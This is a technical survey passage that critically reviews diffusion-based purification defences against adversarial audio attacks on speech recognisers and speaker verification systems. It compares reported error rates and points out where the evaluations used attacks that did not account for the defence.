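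The target was "open all doors" for every short clip, "switch off internet connection" for every medium clip, and the same request to book a table for sixteen at a seafood restaurant for every long clip. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for up to 5,000 iterations. Without a purifier, Deep Speech produced the exact target for 71% of the short clips, 91% of the medium ones and 94% of the long ones. Kühne and colleagues attribute the failures to targets that some clips could not physically produce.

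One purification step cut these success rates to 1.3%, 0.3% and 0.03%. With two or more steps, no attack succeeded, which Kühne and colleagues call a complete defence. But they counted an attack as failed if the transcript differed from the target by even one letter, and they don't report how close the transcripts came.

They report how much of the original speech Deep Speech recovered, as 100% minus the CER. They chose characters over words for a finer measure and give no WER. The table converts their results to CER, in percent, with n* as the number of purification steps.

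| n* | Short, clean | Short, attacked | Medium, clean | Medium, attacked | Long, clean | Long, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 81 | 14 | 79 | 14 | 75 |
| 1 | 28 | 57 | 24 | 65 | 26 | 64 |
| 2 | 35 | 54 | 33 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| 3 | 41 | 52 | 39 | 56 | 42 | 56 |
| 4 | 45 | 52 | 44 | 54 | 48 | 55 |
| 5 | 50 | 54 | 49 | 54 | 53 | 56 |

At two steps, where the defence is supposedly complete, the CER on attacked clips is still 54% to 60%, so an attacker who only wants to make the speech unusable has succeeded. The purifier also more than doubles the CER on clean medium and long clips. By five steps, it has removed most of the attack's effect, and the CERs on clean and attacked clips differ by only three to five points. However, about half of the clean transcript is also wrong.

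The diffusion model may cause much of this damage. Kühne and colleagues used a published DiffWave checkpoint whose 200-step noise schedule matches that of the network Kong and colleagues trained on spoken digits. If it is the same network, its training data contained ten words and no sentences, so a large loss on unrestricted speech would be expected. Training DiffWave on sentences would test this explanation.

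None of the attacks was adaptive. Kühne and colleagues computed the noise using Deep Speech alone and then ran the finished recordings through the purifier. Carlini and Wagner's method is especially fragile in such a test because its final noise is only just strong enough to work, so a small disturbance can undo it. An attacker who knew about the purifier could accept louder noise and use EOT, and the 0% success rate is very weak evidence of how often that attack would fail.

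### Detecting attacks from changes in the transcript

Purification can also reveal an attack. Kühne and colleagues had Deep Speech transcribe each recording before and after purification, then computed the CER between the two transcripts. They classified the recording as an attack if the CER exceeded a threshold. This method needs no training on attacked recordings.

The idea comes from earlier defences such as WaveGuard, described in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023). WaveGuard compares a recording's transcripts before and after simple transformations such as filtering or lowering the sampling rate. The transcript barely changes for clean speech but changes sharply for an attacked recording. Kühne and colleagues replaced the transformations with the diffusion purifier.

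They tested the detector on the 900 clean clips and their 900 attacked versions. They used a tenth of the data to choose the settings, and two purification steps with a threshold of 57% worked best. The results on the remaining clips were as follows:

| Clip length | Attacks detected | Clean clips flagged by mistake | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 98% | 24% | 87% |
| Medium | 94% | 19% | 88% |
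| Long | 96% | 23% | 87% |

The detector misses few attacks, but it flags about one clean clip in five. Half of the clips in the test were attacked, whereas real attacks are presumably rare. If one recording in a thousand were an attack, the detector would, at these error rates, raise more than 200 false alarms for every attack it caught. Many of the false alarms probably occur because the purifier damages clean speech, so a better purifier should reduce them.

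With such a high threshold, the detector would also miss attacks that change only a small part of a sentence. All three targets were completely different from the original sentences, so a successful purifier would change most of the transcript. If an attacker only turned "fifteen" into "fifty" in a long sentence, the CER between the transcripts before and after purification would stay far below 57%, even if the purifier restored the original word.

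An adaptive attack that defeats the purifier also defeats the detector, because Deep Speech transcribes the attacker's sentence both before and after purification and the detector finds no change. Kühne and colleagues say earlier detectors did well against adaptive attacks, but they didn't test their own against one.

Detection is also slow. On an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card, it took 8.4 seconds for the long clips, which last six to seven seconds.

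### WavePurifier

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WavePurifier*, purify the spectrogram instead of the waveform, which lets them treat each frequency band differently. AudioPure treats all frequencies alike, and they argue that this suits single words but not sentences. Their reasons are that recognisers rely mostly on the lower frequencies, where vowels have their characteristic peaks of energy, and that an attacker who optimises a waveform spreads the noise unevenly over the frequencies.

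WavePurifier first separates the recording's spectrogram from its phase, which gives each wave's position in its cycle. It cuts the spectrogram into 256-by-256 squares because the available image diffusion models accept only square inputs. Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned one of these models on spectrograms of clean speech.

The model purifies each square three times, with a different number of steps each time. WavePurifier takes the frequencies below 2 kHz from one result, those from 2 to 4 kHz from another, and those above 4 kHz from the third. It then joins the bands, adds the original phase and converts everything back to sound. A conventional noise-reduction program removes the purifier's remaining noise.

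Because the phase comes from the original input, any change the attacker made to the phase remains after purification. This may matter little against ordinary attacks, since recognisers depend mainly on the spectrogram, but an adaptive attacker could try to exploit it.

Guo and colleagues chose 100 pairs of recordings and target commands, taking the recordings from TIMIT, a collection of spoken sentences lasting around five seconds each. They ran three white-box attacks: Carlini and Wagner's, the one by Qin and colleagues that hides noise behind louder sounds, and SpecPatch, which optimises a small patch of the spectrogram to work in many sentences. The table gives approximate CERs after purification. "Recovered" is the share of recordings with a CER below 25%.

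| Attack | Recogniser | Attack success, undefended | CER after WavePurifier | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | 100% | 10% | 98% |
| Qin and colleagues | Google's Lingvo | 96% | 5% | 100% |
| SpecPatch | DeepSpeech | 87% | 20% | 100% |

WavePurifier had a lower CER than both versions of AudioPure, and the simple transformations and noise-reduction programs recovered at most 64% of the recordings. The 25% threshold is lenient, though, because "call by mob", with a CER of 18%, would count as a successful recovery of "call my mom". For SpecPatch, Guo and colleagues also report a WER of around 30%.

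Such errors matter less for a voice assistant, which can match a garbled transcript to a list of known commands, than for court reporting or medical note-taking, where there is no such list. When Guo and colleagues tried this matching on ten attacked recordings, the CER fell to about 5%.

These results are much better than those of Kühne and colleagues, who measured a CER above 50% against the same Carlini and Wagner attack. The recordings, the version of DeepSpeech and the purifier all differed, so it's hard to say why. One likely reason is that WavePurifier's diffusion model was trained on spectrograms of ordinary speech.

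The results may also be too favourable. Guo and colleagues generated 300 attacked recordings, used them to find the best numbers of steps, and then apparently measured WavePurifier on the same recordings. They also give no error rates for purified clean recordings, on which Kühne and colleagues found that purification did the most harm.

The search for the best number of steps was also limited. Guo and colleagues first found that 40 steps worked best when all frequencies got the same number. They then fixed the highest of three frequency bands at 40 and tried values from 40 to 60 for the other two. The final setting was 56 steps for the lowest band and 40 for the others. They conclude that low frequencies need the most purification, but they never tested giving low frequencies fewer steps than high ones. The result shows that extra steps at low frequencies help, but not whether fewer steps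 at high frequencies would help more.

They also claim to prove that exactly one best number of steps always exists. Their argument adds up two quantities, the difference that remains between clean and attacked inputs after noising, which shrinks with more steps, and Nie and colleagues' limit on the purifier's error, which grows. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives, without one constant that they also leave out of their plot,

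p · e^(−x/2) = C · e^x / √(e^x − 1)

where p is the size of the attacker's change, x grows with the number of steps and C is a constant. Guo and colleagues plot both sides for p = 1 and C = 0.1 and see one crossing. There are in fact two, near x = 0.01 and x = 2.25, and the first is a local maximum. If p is less than about 2.6 times C, the curves never cross and the sum is smallest with no purification at all. The right number of steps therefore has to come from experiments, which is how Guo and colleagues chose it in practice.

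The paper does not test an adaptive attack, because computing gradients through three diffusion runs required more than the 11 GB of memory on the graphics card used. It argues that a realistic attacker would face the same obstacle, and cites earlier adaptive tests in which diffusion defences kept about 70% robust accuracy.

Neither argument is convincing. The paper's own timing tests used a server with eight 48 GB GPUs, and the adjoint method is designed to save memory. The earlier tests used classifiers, whose accuracy is weak evidence of how well a purifier protects a transcript.

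WavePurifier took 8.9 seconds per recording on a desktop computer and 0.58 seconds on the server. DualPure, which works on both the waveform and the spectrogram, is meant to be quicker, but Tan and colleagues designed and tested it for single commands.

### Whisper and speech language models

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested Kühne and colleagues' purifier on the medium version of Whisper, a newer recogniser. In its scenario, an organisation trains the public Whisper model further on one language and keeps the result private. The attacker can't see or query the private model, so they compute noise on the public one and hope it also works on the private one. The noise is meant to cause errors rather than produce a particular sentence, and it is at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech.

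The table gives the WER in percent. CleanUNet is an ordinary speech denoiser. TransferBreaker, Nafez and colleagues' own defence, is a form of adversarial training that includes attacks computed on the public model.

| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| CleanUNet | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
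| Diffusion purifier | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| Adversarial training | 12.9 | 44.0 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

The purifier removes more of the attack than an ordinary denoiser does, so adding noise first or using a diffusion model has some benefit. But it more than doubles the WER on clean speech, and adversarial training beats it on both clean and attacked recordings. Nafez and colleagues conclude that the purifier is impractical when most recordings are harmless. Their results agree with the Deep Speech experiment, although the recogniser, languages and attack are all different.

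The comparison favours TransferBreaker because it was trained on the kind of attack used in the test. When Nafez and colleagues gave the attacker full access to TransferBreaker, the model's WER rose to 57.5% in Polish and 58.3% in Portuguese. The purifier also had an advantage, because the attack was designed without taking it into account. An attack computed through the purifier would probably have raised its WER above the figures in the table.

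If a purifier leaves some of the attack in place, the consequences can be much worse with Whisper than with recognisers that make a separate prediction for each short stretch of sound, such as Wav2Vec2. Those recognisers tend to make local mistakes like broken-up words. When noise corrupts Whisper's internal representation of the sound, Whisper may produce repeated text or fluent text that has nothing to do with the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. Someone who read only the transcript would have no reason to suspect an error.

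Speech language models, which answer spoken input directly, often use a speech tokenizer to turn sound into a sequence of discrete units. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) presents an attack on these tokenizers, T-SemAttack, and tests several defences against it on English speech. After one ordinary denoiser, the attack still caused a WER of 96.8% on Whisper and 42.9% on another recogniser, VibeVoice-ASR. AudioPure was the best defence tested, with a WER of 21.6%. Some of those errors may come from AudioPure itself, because the same approach badly damaged clean speech in the other experiments. The attack also appears not to have been adapted to AudioPure.

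An attacker who accounts for the purifier might try to make it output the target sentence. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) describes a similar attack on speech enhancement models, which clean up noisy recordings. Noise hidden behind the original speech gave the enhanced recording an entirely different meaning. The attack worked on models that predict the clean speech directly, but diffusion models that draw random noise as they run were inherently more robust.

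That is encouraging for diffusion purifiers, and it is closer to an adaptive test on sentences than the experiments on Deep Speech, Lingvo and Whisper. But an enhancement model may add far more random noise than a purifier that runs for two steps, and attackers can average over randomness. An adaptive test on sentences still has to be done for a purifier followed by a recogniser.

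## Speaker verification: purifiers guided by spectrograms and text

A speaker verification system checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Phones and online services use such systems to control access, and the words spoken often don't matter. A purifier for these systems therefore has to preserve the speaker's voice. AudioPure could alter the voice without harm as long as "seven" still sounded like "seven", but the same change would make a verification system lock out the genuine user.

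### How verification works

The user first records a sample of their voice, a step called enrolment. When somebody later claims to be that user, a neural network converts the enrolment sample and the new recording into two embeddings. An embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers, and the network learns to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person. The system then computes a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between the embeddings:

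s = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The system accepts the speaker if the score s is above a threshold. Accepting an impostor is a false accept, and rejecting the genuine user is a false reject. An attacker with access to the network can follow the gradient of s to adjust the new recording, raising the score to impersonate someone or lowering it to lock them out.

Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false-accept and false-reject rates are equal. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. Under attack, the EER can be much higher because impostors' doctored recordings score higher than genuine users' recordings.

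The EER somewhat overstates how well a defence would work in practice. Researchers set the threshold using the attacked and purified recordings, but a real service has to set it in advance. If a purifier lowered every score by the same amount, the EER would stay the same, but the service's old threshold would reject many genuine users.

### DAP

Bai, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, proposed DAP, which they describe as the first diffusion-based defence for speaker verification. Like AudioPure, it purifies the waveform with the DiffWave network. The main difference is that DAP's network also receives a spectrogram of the recording as an extra input, called a condition. The spectrogram helps the network restore details of the voice that it could not recover from a noisy waveform alone.

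Bai and colleagues trained DAP on VoxCeleb2, a large collection of speech from YouTube videos, using recordings they had attacked with PGD. They don't explain exactly how the training uses these recordings, but presumably the network learns to produce the clean waveform from the attacked spectrogram. DAP therefore lacks AudioPure's advantage of needing only clean data.

#### Whether DAP adds noise first

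According to the abstract, diagram and method section of the DAP paper, DAP adds noise to the recording and then denoises it. But *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, which has the same first author, says that DAP adds no noise and runs the full reverse process directly on the attacked recording.

The method as published in 2023 adds noise first. It's less clear that the experiments did, because the paper never gives a value for t*. The paper cites Nie and colleagues' theorem about the forward process to argue that some t* must make clean and attacked recordings hardest to tell apart. But the theorem would put that t* at the very end of the process, where only noise is left.

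The paper lists the six noise variances that DAP uses for denoising, which run from 0.0001 to 0.35. If the added noise matched the start of denoising, it would have a standard deviation of 0.72, about 29 times AudioPure's default, and would drown out most speech. It is hard to see how the purified recordings could then have stayed so close to the originals. This supports the later description, but not decisively, because the reverse steps also add noise.

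If DAP adds no noise at the start, the attacker's change reaches the denoiser intact, and the defence depends much more on what the network learned from attacked recordings.

#### The condition comes from attacked audio

Whichever description is right, the condition creates a risk that AudioPure doesn't have. The defender has no clean copy of the recording, so DAP must compute the spectrogram from the attacked one, and the spectrogram that guides the network in rebuilding the speech therefore includes the attacker's change. Adding noise to the waveform doesn't help unless the defender computes the spectrogram afterward, which Bai and colleagues don't describe.

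Training on attacked recordings may teach the network to ignore the changes an attack makes, at least for attacks similar to those in training. An adaptive attacker could still get around the added noise by targeting the spectrogram.

Bai and colleagues tested two versions of DAP trained for different lengths of time, but didn't test it without the condition. The table gives the EER in percent on 1,000 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1, a companion collection. The verifier is ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker network, and BIM is an iterative attack closely related to PGD.

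| Defence | Clean | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| Median filter | 27.9 | 27.6 | 26.1 |
| Gaussian filter | 11.0 | 26.7 | 13.9 |
| TERA, a network that rebuilds the spectrogram | 20.9 | 48.4 | 26.5 |
| Added noise, standard deviation 0.005 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Added noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| DAP, 1,000 training iterations | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
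| DAP, 80,000 training iterations | 1.3 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

Longer training halved the EER on clean recordings but doubled it under PGD, which is odd because DAP trained on PGD attacks. The network may have learned to follow the spectrogram more closely, including the part that came from the attacker, but that doesn't explain why the BIM results improved slightly.

#### How good the results are

Both versions of DAP reverse most of the attacks' effect on ECAPA-TDNN. Without a defence, its EER under either attack is far worse than guessing, but with DAP it is between 2% and 7%. The filters and TERA do much worse than DAP, and most of them also make the system nearly unusable on clean recordings.

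Simply adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, however, does about as well as the first version of DAP. The two differ by at most 0.4 percentage points in any column, or roughly two pairs of each kind if about half of the 1,000 pairs came from impostors. The second version of DAP is better on clean recordings and worse under PGD.

In a further experiment, Bai and colleagues ran the attacks for 10, 20, 50 and 100 iterations against two verifiers. Added noise had a lower EER than DAP in six of the eight tests on ECAPA-TDNN, but DAP had the lower EER in all eight on Fast-ResNet34. The gap never exceeded 1.1 points.

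Some of the paper's figures also disagree. In the further experiment, 50 iterations of PGD raised ECAPA-TDNN's undefended EER to 98.7%, but the table gives 91.7%. DAP's EER was 4.3%, which matches neither version. Bai and colleagues don't say what changed.

They also call PGD an ℓ2 attack and BIM an ℓ∞ attack but give both the same budget, 30. On the usual 16-bit scale, 30 is about a thousandth of the loudest possible sample, which makes sense as a limit on the change to each sample but not on the ℓ2 size of the change to a whole recording. The 2026 paper pairs an ℓ∞ budget of 30 with an ℓ2 budget of 6,400. With an ℓ2 budget of 30 on that scale, the change would be far quieter than the one they measured, which was about 35 decibels below the speech. The claim that DAP resists both kinds of attack is therefore doubtful.

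The attackers in these tests didn't know about DAP, as Bai and colleagues say in their conclusion. The tests were also easy because they used PGD, the same attack that had produced DAP's training data. In the 2026 paper's comparison of several purifiers, DAP let through far more of the attack than AudioPure or plain noise did.

#### Sound quality

DAP has a clearer advantage over added noise in how the purified speech sounds. Bai and colleagues measured this with PESQ, which predicts how listeners would rate a recording on a scale from about 1 to 4.6. Recordings purified by DAP scored 3.1, compared with 1.6 for added noise and 1.2 for a median filter. The order was the same on an intelligibility measure with a maximum of 1, where the three methods scored 0.93, 0.87 and 0.63. On a third measure, which compares the waveforms directly, added noise did slightly better than DAP, with 12.6 decibels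 to DAP's 11.5.

Five listeners also heard 50 recordings purified by DAP. They noticed no difference from the original in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36%, and significant noise in 12%.

Good sound quality is useful if a person later listens to the recording or another program transcribes it. PESQ scores matter little for a service that only checks who is speaking, because it can discard the purified audio after scoring it. The scores also don't show whether the voice is intact, since a recording can sound clean and natural but still seem to come from someone else.

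### Guiding the purifier with text

A transcript is in one respect a safer condition than a spectrogram, because a tiny change to the sound alters the spectrogram slightly but leaves the transcript unchanged unless the recogniser hears a different word. Attacks on verifiers rarely change the recognised words. In the 2026 paper, Whisper's transcripts of VoxCeleb recordings that had been attacked to fool ECAPA-TDNN had a word error rate of 4.7% relative to the clean versions.

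In *Textual-Driven Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2024) present TDAP, a defence that extracts text from the recording with a large pretrained audio language model and uses that text to guide the diffusion purifier. They argue that earlier purifiers used only the sound, not the words, and that the purified audio wasn't good enough. They report that TDAP significantly improves robustness.

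The drawback of text guidance is that a transcript contains almost no information about the voice. Two people reading the same sentence have the same transcript, yet the verifier must tell them apart. A transcript identifies the speech sounds, which can keep the purifier from turning one vowel into another while denoising, but information about the speaker's identity still has to come from the attacked audio.

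An adaptive attacker could also target the transcript by trying to fool the recogniser and the verifier with the same recording. Whisper is vulnerable to attacks designed for it, but this would be harder than attacking the verifier alone because one small change would have to fool both models.

### Purifying a compressed spectrogram

DAP's waveform model has to process every sample of a recording, which is slow for recordings that last several seconds. Bai, Zhang and Li (2024) tried to speed this up in *Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification by Two-Stage Diffusion Models*. Their defence, TDP, runs diffusion on a latent representation of a Mel spectrogram, which is learned and more compact than the spectrogram itself. A vocoder then generates a new waveform from the resulting spectrogram.

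According to the 2026 paper, TDP is more efficient than purifying the waveform step by step, but the vocoder reduces the audio quality. A Mel spectrogram doesn't record phase, so the vocoder has to generate it, whereas WavePurifier reused the original phase. Generating a new phase discards anything the attacker hid in the original phase but adds errors.

Converting the cleaned spectrogram back to a waveform is partly redundant for verification, because ECAPA-TDNN begins by converting the waveform into 80 frequency bands, much like a Mel spectrogram. A purifier could in principle pass its spectrogram straight to the verifier, but it would then have to match that verifier's input format, while a purifier that outputs sound works with any verifier.

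### The Mask Diffusion Detector

The Mask Diffusion Detector (*MDD*; Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides part of a recording's spectrogram and uses a diffusion model, guided by a transcript, to fill in the gaps. It can repair the recording or flag it as an attack.

MDD first transcribes the recording with the small version of Whisper, and a second network turns the transcript into a vector that guides the diffusion model. MDD then masks random squares of the Mel spectrogram, each 16 by 16 values, and adds noise. The diffusion model restores the spectrogram, and a vocoder converts it to sound.

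MDD's forward process differs from the usual one. Instead of pure Gaussian noise, it mixes in a masked copy of the spectrogram with some noise on top:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (x_m + 0.1 · z)

Here x is the original spectrogram, x_m is the masked copy and z is standard Gaussian noise. If the masked squares are set to zero, they fade out as ᾱ_t shrinks, as everything does in ordinary diffusion. The unmasked squares don't fade, because x_m replaces what x loses. The standard deviation of the noise never exceeds 0.1. The model therefore has to fill in the masked squares and remove light noise from the rest.

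Masking just a tenth of the spectrogram should help preserve the voice, but it leaves only the light noise and the denoiser to act against the attack in the other nine-tenths.

Bai and colleagues trained MDD only on clean speech, about 100 hours from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They tested it on 1,000 VoxCeleb1 recordings and 1,000 attacked versions, which they made by running PGD against ECAPA-TDNN for 50 iterations.

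#### Detecting and repairing attacks

MDD scores every recording before and after purification. A large difference between the two scores suggests an attack, because purification should remove whatever raised the score. Kühne and colleagues' detector for speech recognition worked similarly but compared transcripts.

The table gives the percentage of attacks detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean recordings. It also gives the EER after purification, in percent.

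| Purifier | Attacks detected | EER, clean | EER, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.4 | 73.2 |
| MDD, nothing masked | 95.0 | 6.0 | 19.2 |
| MDD, 10% masked | 96.9 | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| MDD, 25% masked | 94.0 | 6.2 | 17.6 |
| MDD, 50% masked | 76.3 | 18.8 | 27.6 |
| MDD, 75% masked | 57.3 | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| MDD, everything masked | 47.6 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| DAP, retrained | 71.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 |

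When the whole spectrogram is masked, the model has to rely on the transcript, and the verifier performs at chance on the resulting speech. This is good evidence that text alone can't preserve a voice. Bai and colleagues didn't test MDD without text, so we don't know how much the transcript helps when most of the spectrogram is visible.

Masking itself seems to contribute little. With 10% of the spectrogram masked, the model detects about 19 more of the 1,000 attacks than with no masking, and the EER is two points lower on clean recordings and about one point lower under attack. Each row comes from a separately trained model, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

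MDD is much better at detecting attacks than at repairing the attacked recordings. After purification the EER is 18%, which is more than four times MDD's EER on clean recordings and about 13 times that of the unprotected verifier, although Bai and colleagues describe the purified performance as close to that on clean speech. Detection is easier because the score only has to move noticeably, while repair requires the purifier to bring it back to the right side of the threshold.

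Like other detectors, MDD raises false alarms. At the setting in the table, it would flag one genuine user in twenty, more than three times the verifier's ordinary error rate. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but modestly lowers the detection rate. The 2026 paper gives a detection rate of 94.1% when MDD flags only 1% of clean recordings.

#### The comparison with DAP

MDD does much better than DAP in the table, but this doesn't show that MDD is better than a well-trained DAP. Bai and colleagues trained DAP on LibriSpeech and then fine-tuned it on attacked VoxCeleb1 recordings, whereas the original version was trained on the much larger VoxCeleb2. Their DAP has an EER of 31.2% on clean recordings, compared with 1.3% in its original test. A verifier that makes errors on almost a third of clean recordings is barely usable, so the comparison mainly shows that DAP does badly with this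 training.

Bai and colleagues limited the training data to make the comparison fair. The three neural audio codecs in the test, which compress speech and reconstruct it, also did badly after retraining, with EERs of 33% to 51% on clean recordings. MDD may simply need less data than its rivals, which would be an advantage but not the same as being more robust.

#### What an informed attacker could do

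The PGD attacks in these tests used full access to the ECAPA-TDNN verifier but targeted only that model. As with Kühne and colleagues' detector, a change that survives purification would defeat both the repair and the detection. Computing gradients through up to 1,000 diffusion steps takes substantial computing resources, but the adjoint method and BPDA are both designed to reduce the amount needed.

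The later adaptive tests in the 2026 paper don't fill this gap, because they use AudioPure to represent earlier diffusion purifiers and leave out DAP, TDAP, TDP and MDD. The papers on all four also share authors, so independent tests would be valuable even if the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

### Removing protective noise

Some people add faint noise to their recordings so that voice-cloning software can't copy their voice. A purifier can't distinguish this protective noise from an attack. *De-AntiFake* (2025) reports that existing purifiers systematically distort speaker embeddings, which makes the cleaned recordings less useful for cloning. *VocalBridge* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers remove protective noise better than denoisers built for speech recognition, but not completely. Both papers present new purifiers designed to overcome these limits, so protective noise alone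 is not a dependable safeguard. Embedding distortion is also a concern for ordinary verification, because a purifier that shifts a genuine user's embedding makes a false reject more likely.

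## Speaker verification: added noise without denoising

Almost all of a diffusion purifier's running time goes into removing noise, since adding it takes a single line of arithmetic. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, a preprint from July 2026, Bai, Chen and colleagues tested whether defending speaker verification requires denoising. They switched off AudioPure's denoiser, kept the added noise, and found that the defence worked about as well as before. They then built a new defence that adds noise partly designed by a neural network.

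### AudioPure without its denoiser

The test used the ECAPA-TDNN verifier and 4,000 pairs of VoxCeleb1 recordings, half from the same speaker and half from different speakers. The attack was MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD with momentum. At each iteration, the attacker adds the new gradient to a running total, then moves each audio sample one unit up or down depending on the total's sign. No sample may change by more than 30 units, presumably on the usual 16-bit scale. After 50 iterations, the attack raised the undefended verifier's EER from 1.25% to 69.35%.

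The table gives the EER in percent with the full purifier and with the noise alone. It gives running time as a fraction of the recording's length.

| t* | Full, clean | Full, attacked | Full, time | Noise alone, clean | Noise alone, attacked | Noise alone, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 0.078 | 2.80 | 4.05 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 0.133 | 4.15 | 4.90 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 0.212 | 5.70 | 5.95 | 0.007 |

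With 2,000 pairs of each kind, one pair changes the EER by 0.05 points. At t* = 1, the two versions differ by about two pairs on clean recordings and four on attacked ones. Repeating a test can change the result by more than that. For the same attack, the full purifier's EER at t* = 2 is 4.70% in this table but 5.10% in another of the paper's tables. The first two rows are therefore ties. At t* = 3, noise alone is better by 0.70 points on clean recordings and 1.05 on attacked ones, which is probably a real difference.

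Noise alone is also about eleven times faster at t* = 1. Most of the remaining 0.007 is probably the time taken to run the verifier, which the timings include.

Bai and colleagues also tested a third version, as a control, that applied only the change in volume, because the forward process makes the recording slightly quieter as well as noisier. The EER stayed at 1.25% and 69.35%, and they conclude that the noise provides most of the robustness.

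The control's result was almost certain in advance, because AudioPure lowers the volume by only 0.03% even at t* = 3, and volume probably doesn't affect the verifier. Bai and colleagues built their verifiers with the toolkit described in *Wespeaker* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2022). Its standard recipe takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band and subtracts the recording's average, which cancels any uniform change in volume. The comparison between noise alone and the full purifier is the informative part of the experiment.

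### Why the two versions tied

One reason is that AudioPure's denoiser removed almost none of the noise. At t* = 1, the forward process adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Bai and colleagues measured the quality of attacked recordings after the full purifier and after plain noise of that strength. The speech was 12.49 decibels louder than the distortion with the purifier and 12.42 decibels louder with plain noise, so the denoiser removed less than 2% of the noise energy. The predicted listener ratings were 1.442 with the purifier and 1.437 with plain noise.

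They don't explain this. The network may have been trained on the wrong kind of speech. They used AudioPure's published model, which Wu and colleagues had taken from a network trained on recordings of the ten spoken digits, whereas VoxCeleb consists of speech from YouTube. That mismatch would also explain why more denoising steps made verification worse. Alternatively, the denoiser may work but then put noise back. Each reverse step adds a little fresh noise, and in Wu and colleagues' formula the noise at the last step has a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as the noise added before denoising. Many diffusion samplers leave out the fresh noise at that step, and it's unclear whether this one did.

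Either way, the tie at t* = 1 shows only that this denoiser added nothing to this defence, not that denoising is useless in general.

The verifier's training may be another reason. The standard recipe that Wang and colleagues give adds either background sound from the MUSAN collection or simulated room echo to each training recording with a probability of 60%. Bai and colleagues say only that they followed common practice with the toolkit, but if they used this recipe, ECAPA-TDNN had already learned to recognise voices through noise and so had much less need of a denoiser.

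AudioPure's certification results on spoken digits are consistent with this. At the lower of the two noise levels and with no attack, the denoiser helped the ordinary classifier, but a classifier trained on noisy clips did slightly better without one. So a denoiser can make up for a classifier's lack of training on noise. Bai and colleagues didn't test an ECAPA-TDNN trained without noisy data, which would show whether the tie depends on its training.

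The results also depend on which system the attack targets. For their main comparison of defences, they computed the attacks on the bare verifier and then purified the finished recordings. They are less explicit about the test of noise alone, but they almost certainly did the same there, because AudioPure's EERs at t* = 1 are identical in both tests (2.90% and 3.85%). When they later attacked AudioPure itself, its EER was 10.40%.

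The test therefore shows that random noise spoils an attack whose designer didn't expect any. This is unsurprising because the noise at t* = 1 is about 13 times as strong as the attacker's change.

### Learned noise

The Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor, or PnP, keeps the noise and tries to make it less harmful to clean speech. "Positive-incentive" noise is noise that makes a task easier, in the formal sense of reducing the uncertainty about the right answer. A neural network with DiffWave's design looks at the recording x and produces a pattern u(x), which PnP mixes with Gaussian noise z:

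noise(x) = λ · u(x) + √(1 − λ²) · z

Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.7, which gives the learned and random parts nearly equal weight. The main version, PnP-Diff, then combines this noise with the recording just as a diffusion model's forward process does:

x̂ = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise(x)

PnP-Diff uses t = 1 by default, and PnP-Diff-2 uses t = 2. A simpler version, PnP-Gaussian, adds the noise to the recording without either square-root factor.

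As printed, the formula scales u(x) to an ℓ2 norm of 1, which would be negligible next to the Gaussian part when spread over a recording's tens of thousands of samples. But PnP-Diff's output is about as distorted as a recording with plain noise of 0.01, which suggests that the two parts have similar strength and that the code scales u(x) differently.

To train the network, Bai and colleagues need pairs of recordings, one clean (x) and one attacked. They purify both and compare the results with the clean original, using the verifier's similarity score s. The loss is

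max(0, m − s(x, x̂)) + max(0, m − s(x, x̂_adv)) + γ · (energy of the noise)

where x̂ is the purified clean recording and x̂_adv the purified attacked one. The first two terms are hinge losses. Each is positive while the similarity is below the margin m and drops to zero once it reaches m, so training stops pushing on recordings that already match well enough. PnP-Diff uses a margin of 0.9. The last term discourages loud noise. The verifier itself doesn't change during training.

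This loss replaces the formal definition because the uncertainty of a verification score is hard to calculate. Training with it resembles adversarial training, except that it updates a network in front of the verifier instead of the verifier itself. PnP therefore lacks one of AudioPure's advantages, since it needs attacked recordings and a verifier for training. PnP-Diff was trained on 50-iteration PGD attacks against ECAPA-TDNN, the same verifier used in most of the tests.

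The defence did carry over to other verifiers. Bai and colleagues put the same network in front of three more and computed MI-FGSM attacks separately for each. PnP-Diff reduced the EERs under attack from between 57% and 70% to 2.90% for CAM++ and 0.70% for each of two ResNet-based networks. These attacks also seem to have been computed without accounting for the purifier. Plain noise wasn't reported for the three verifiers, so it's unclear how much the learned part contributed.

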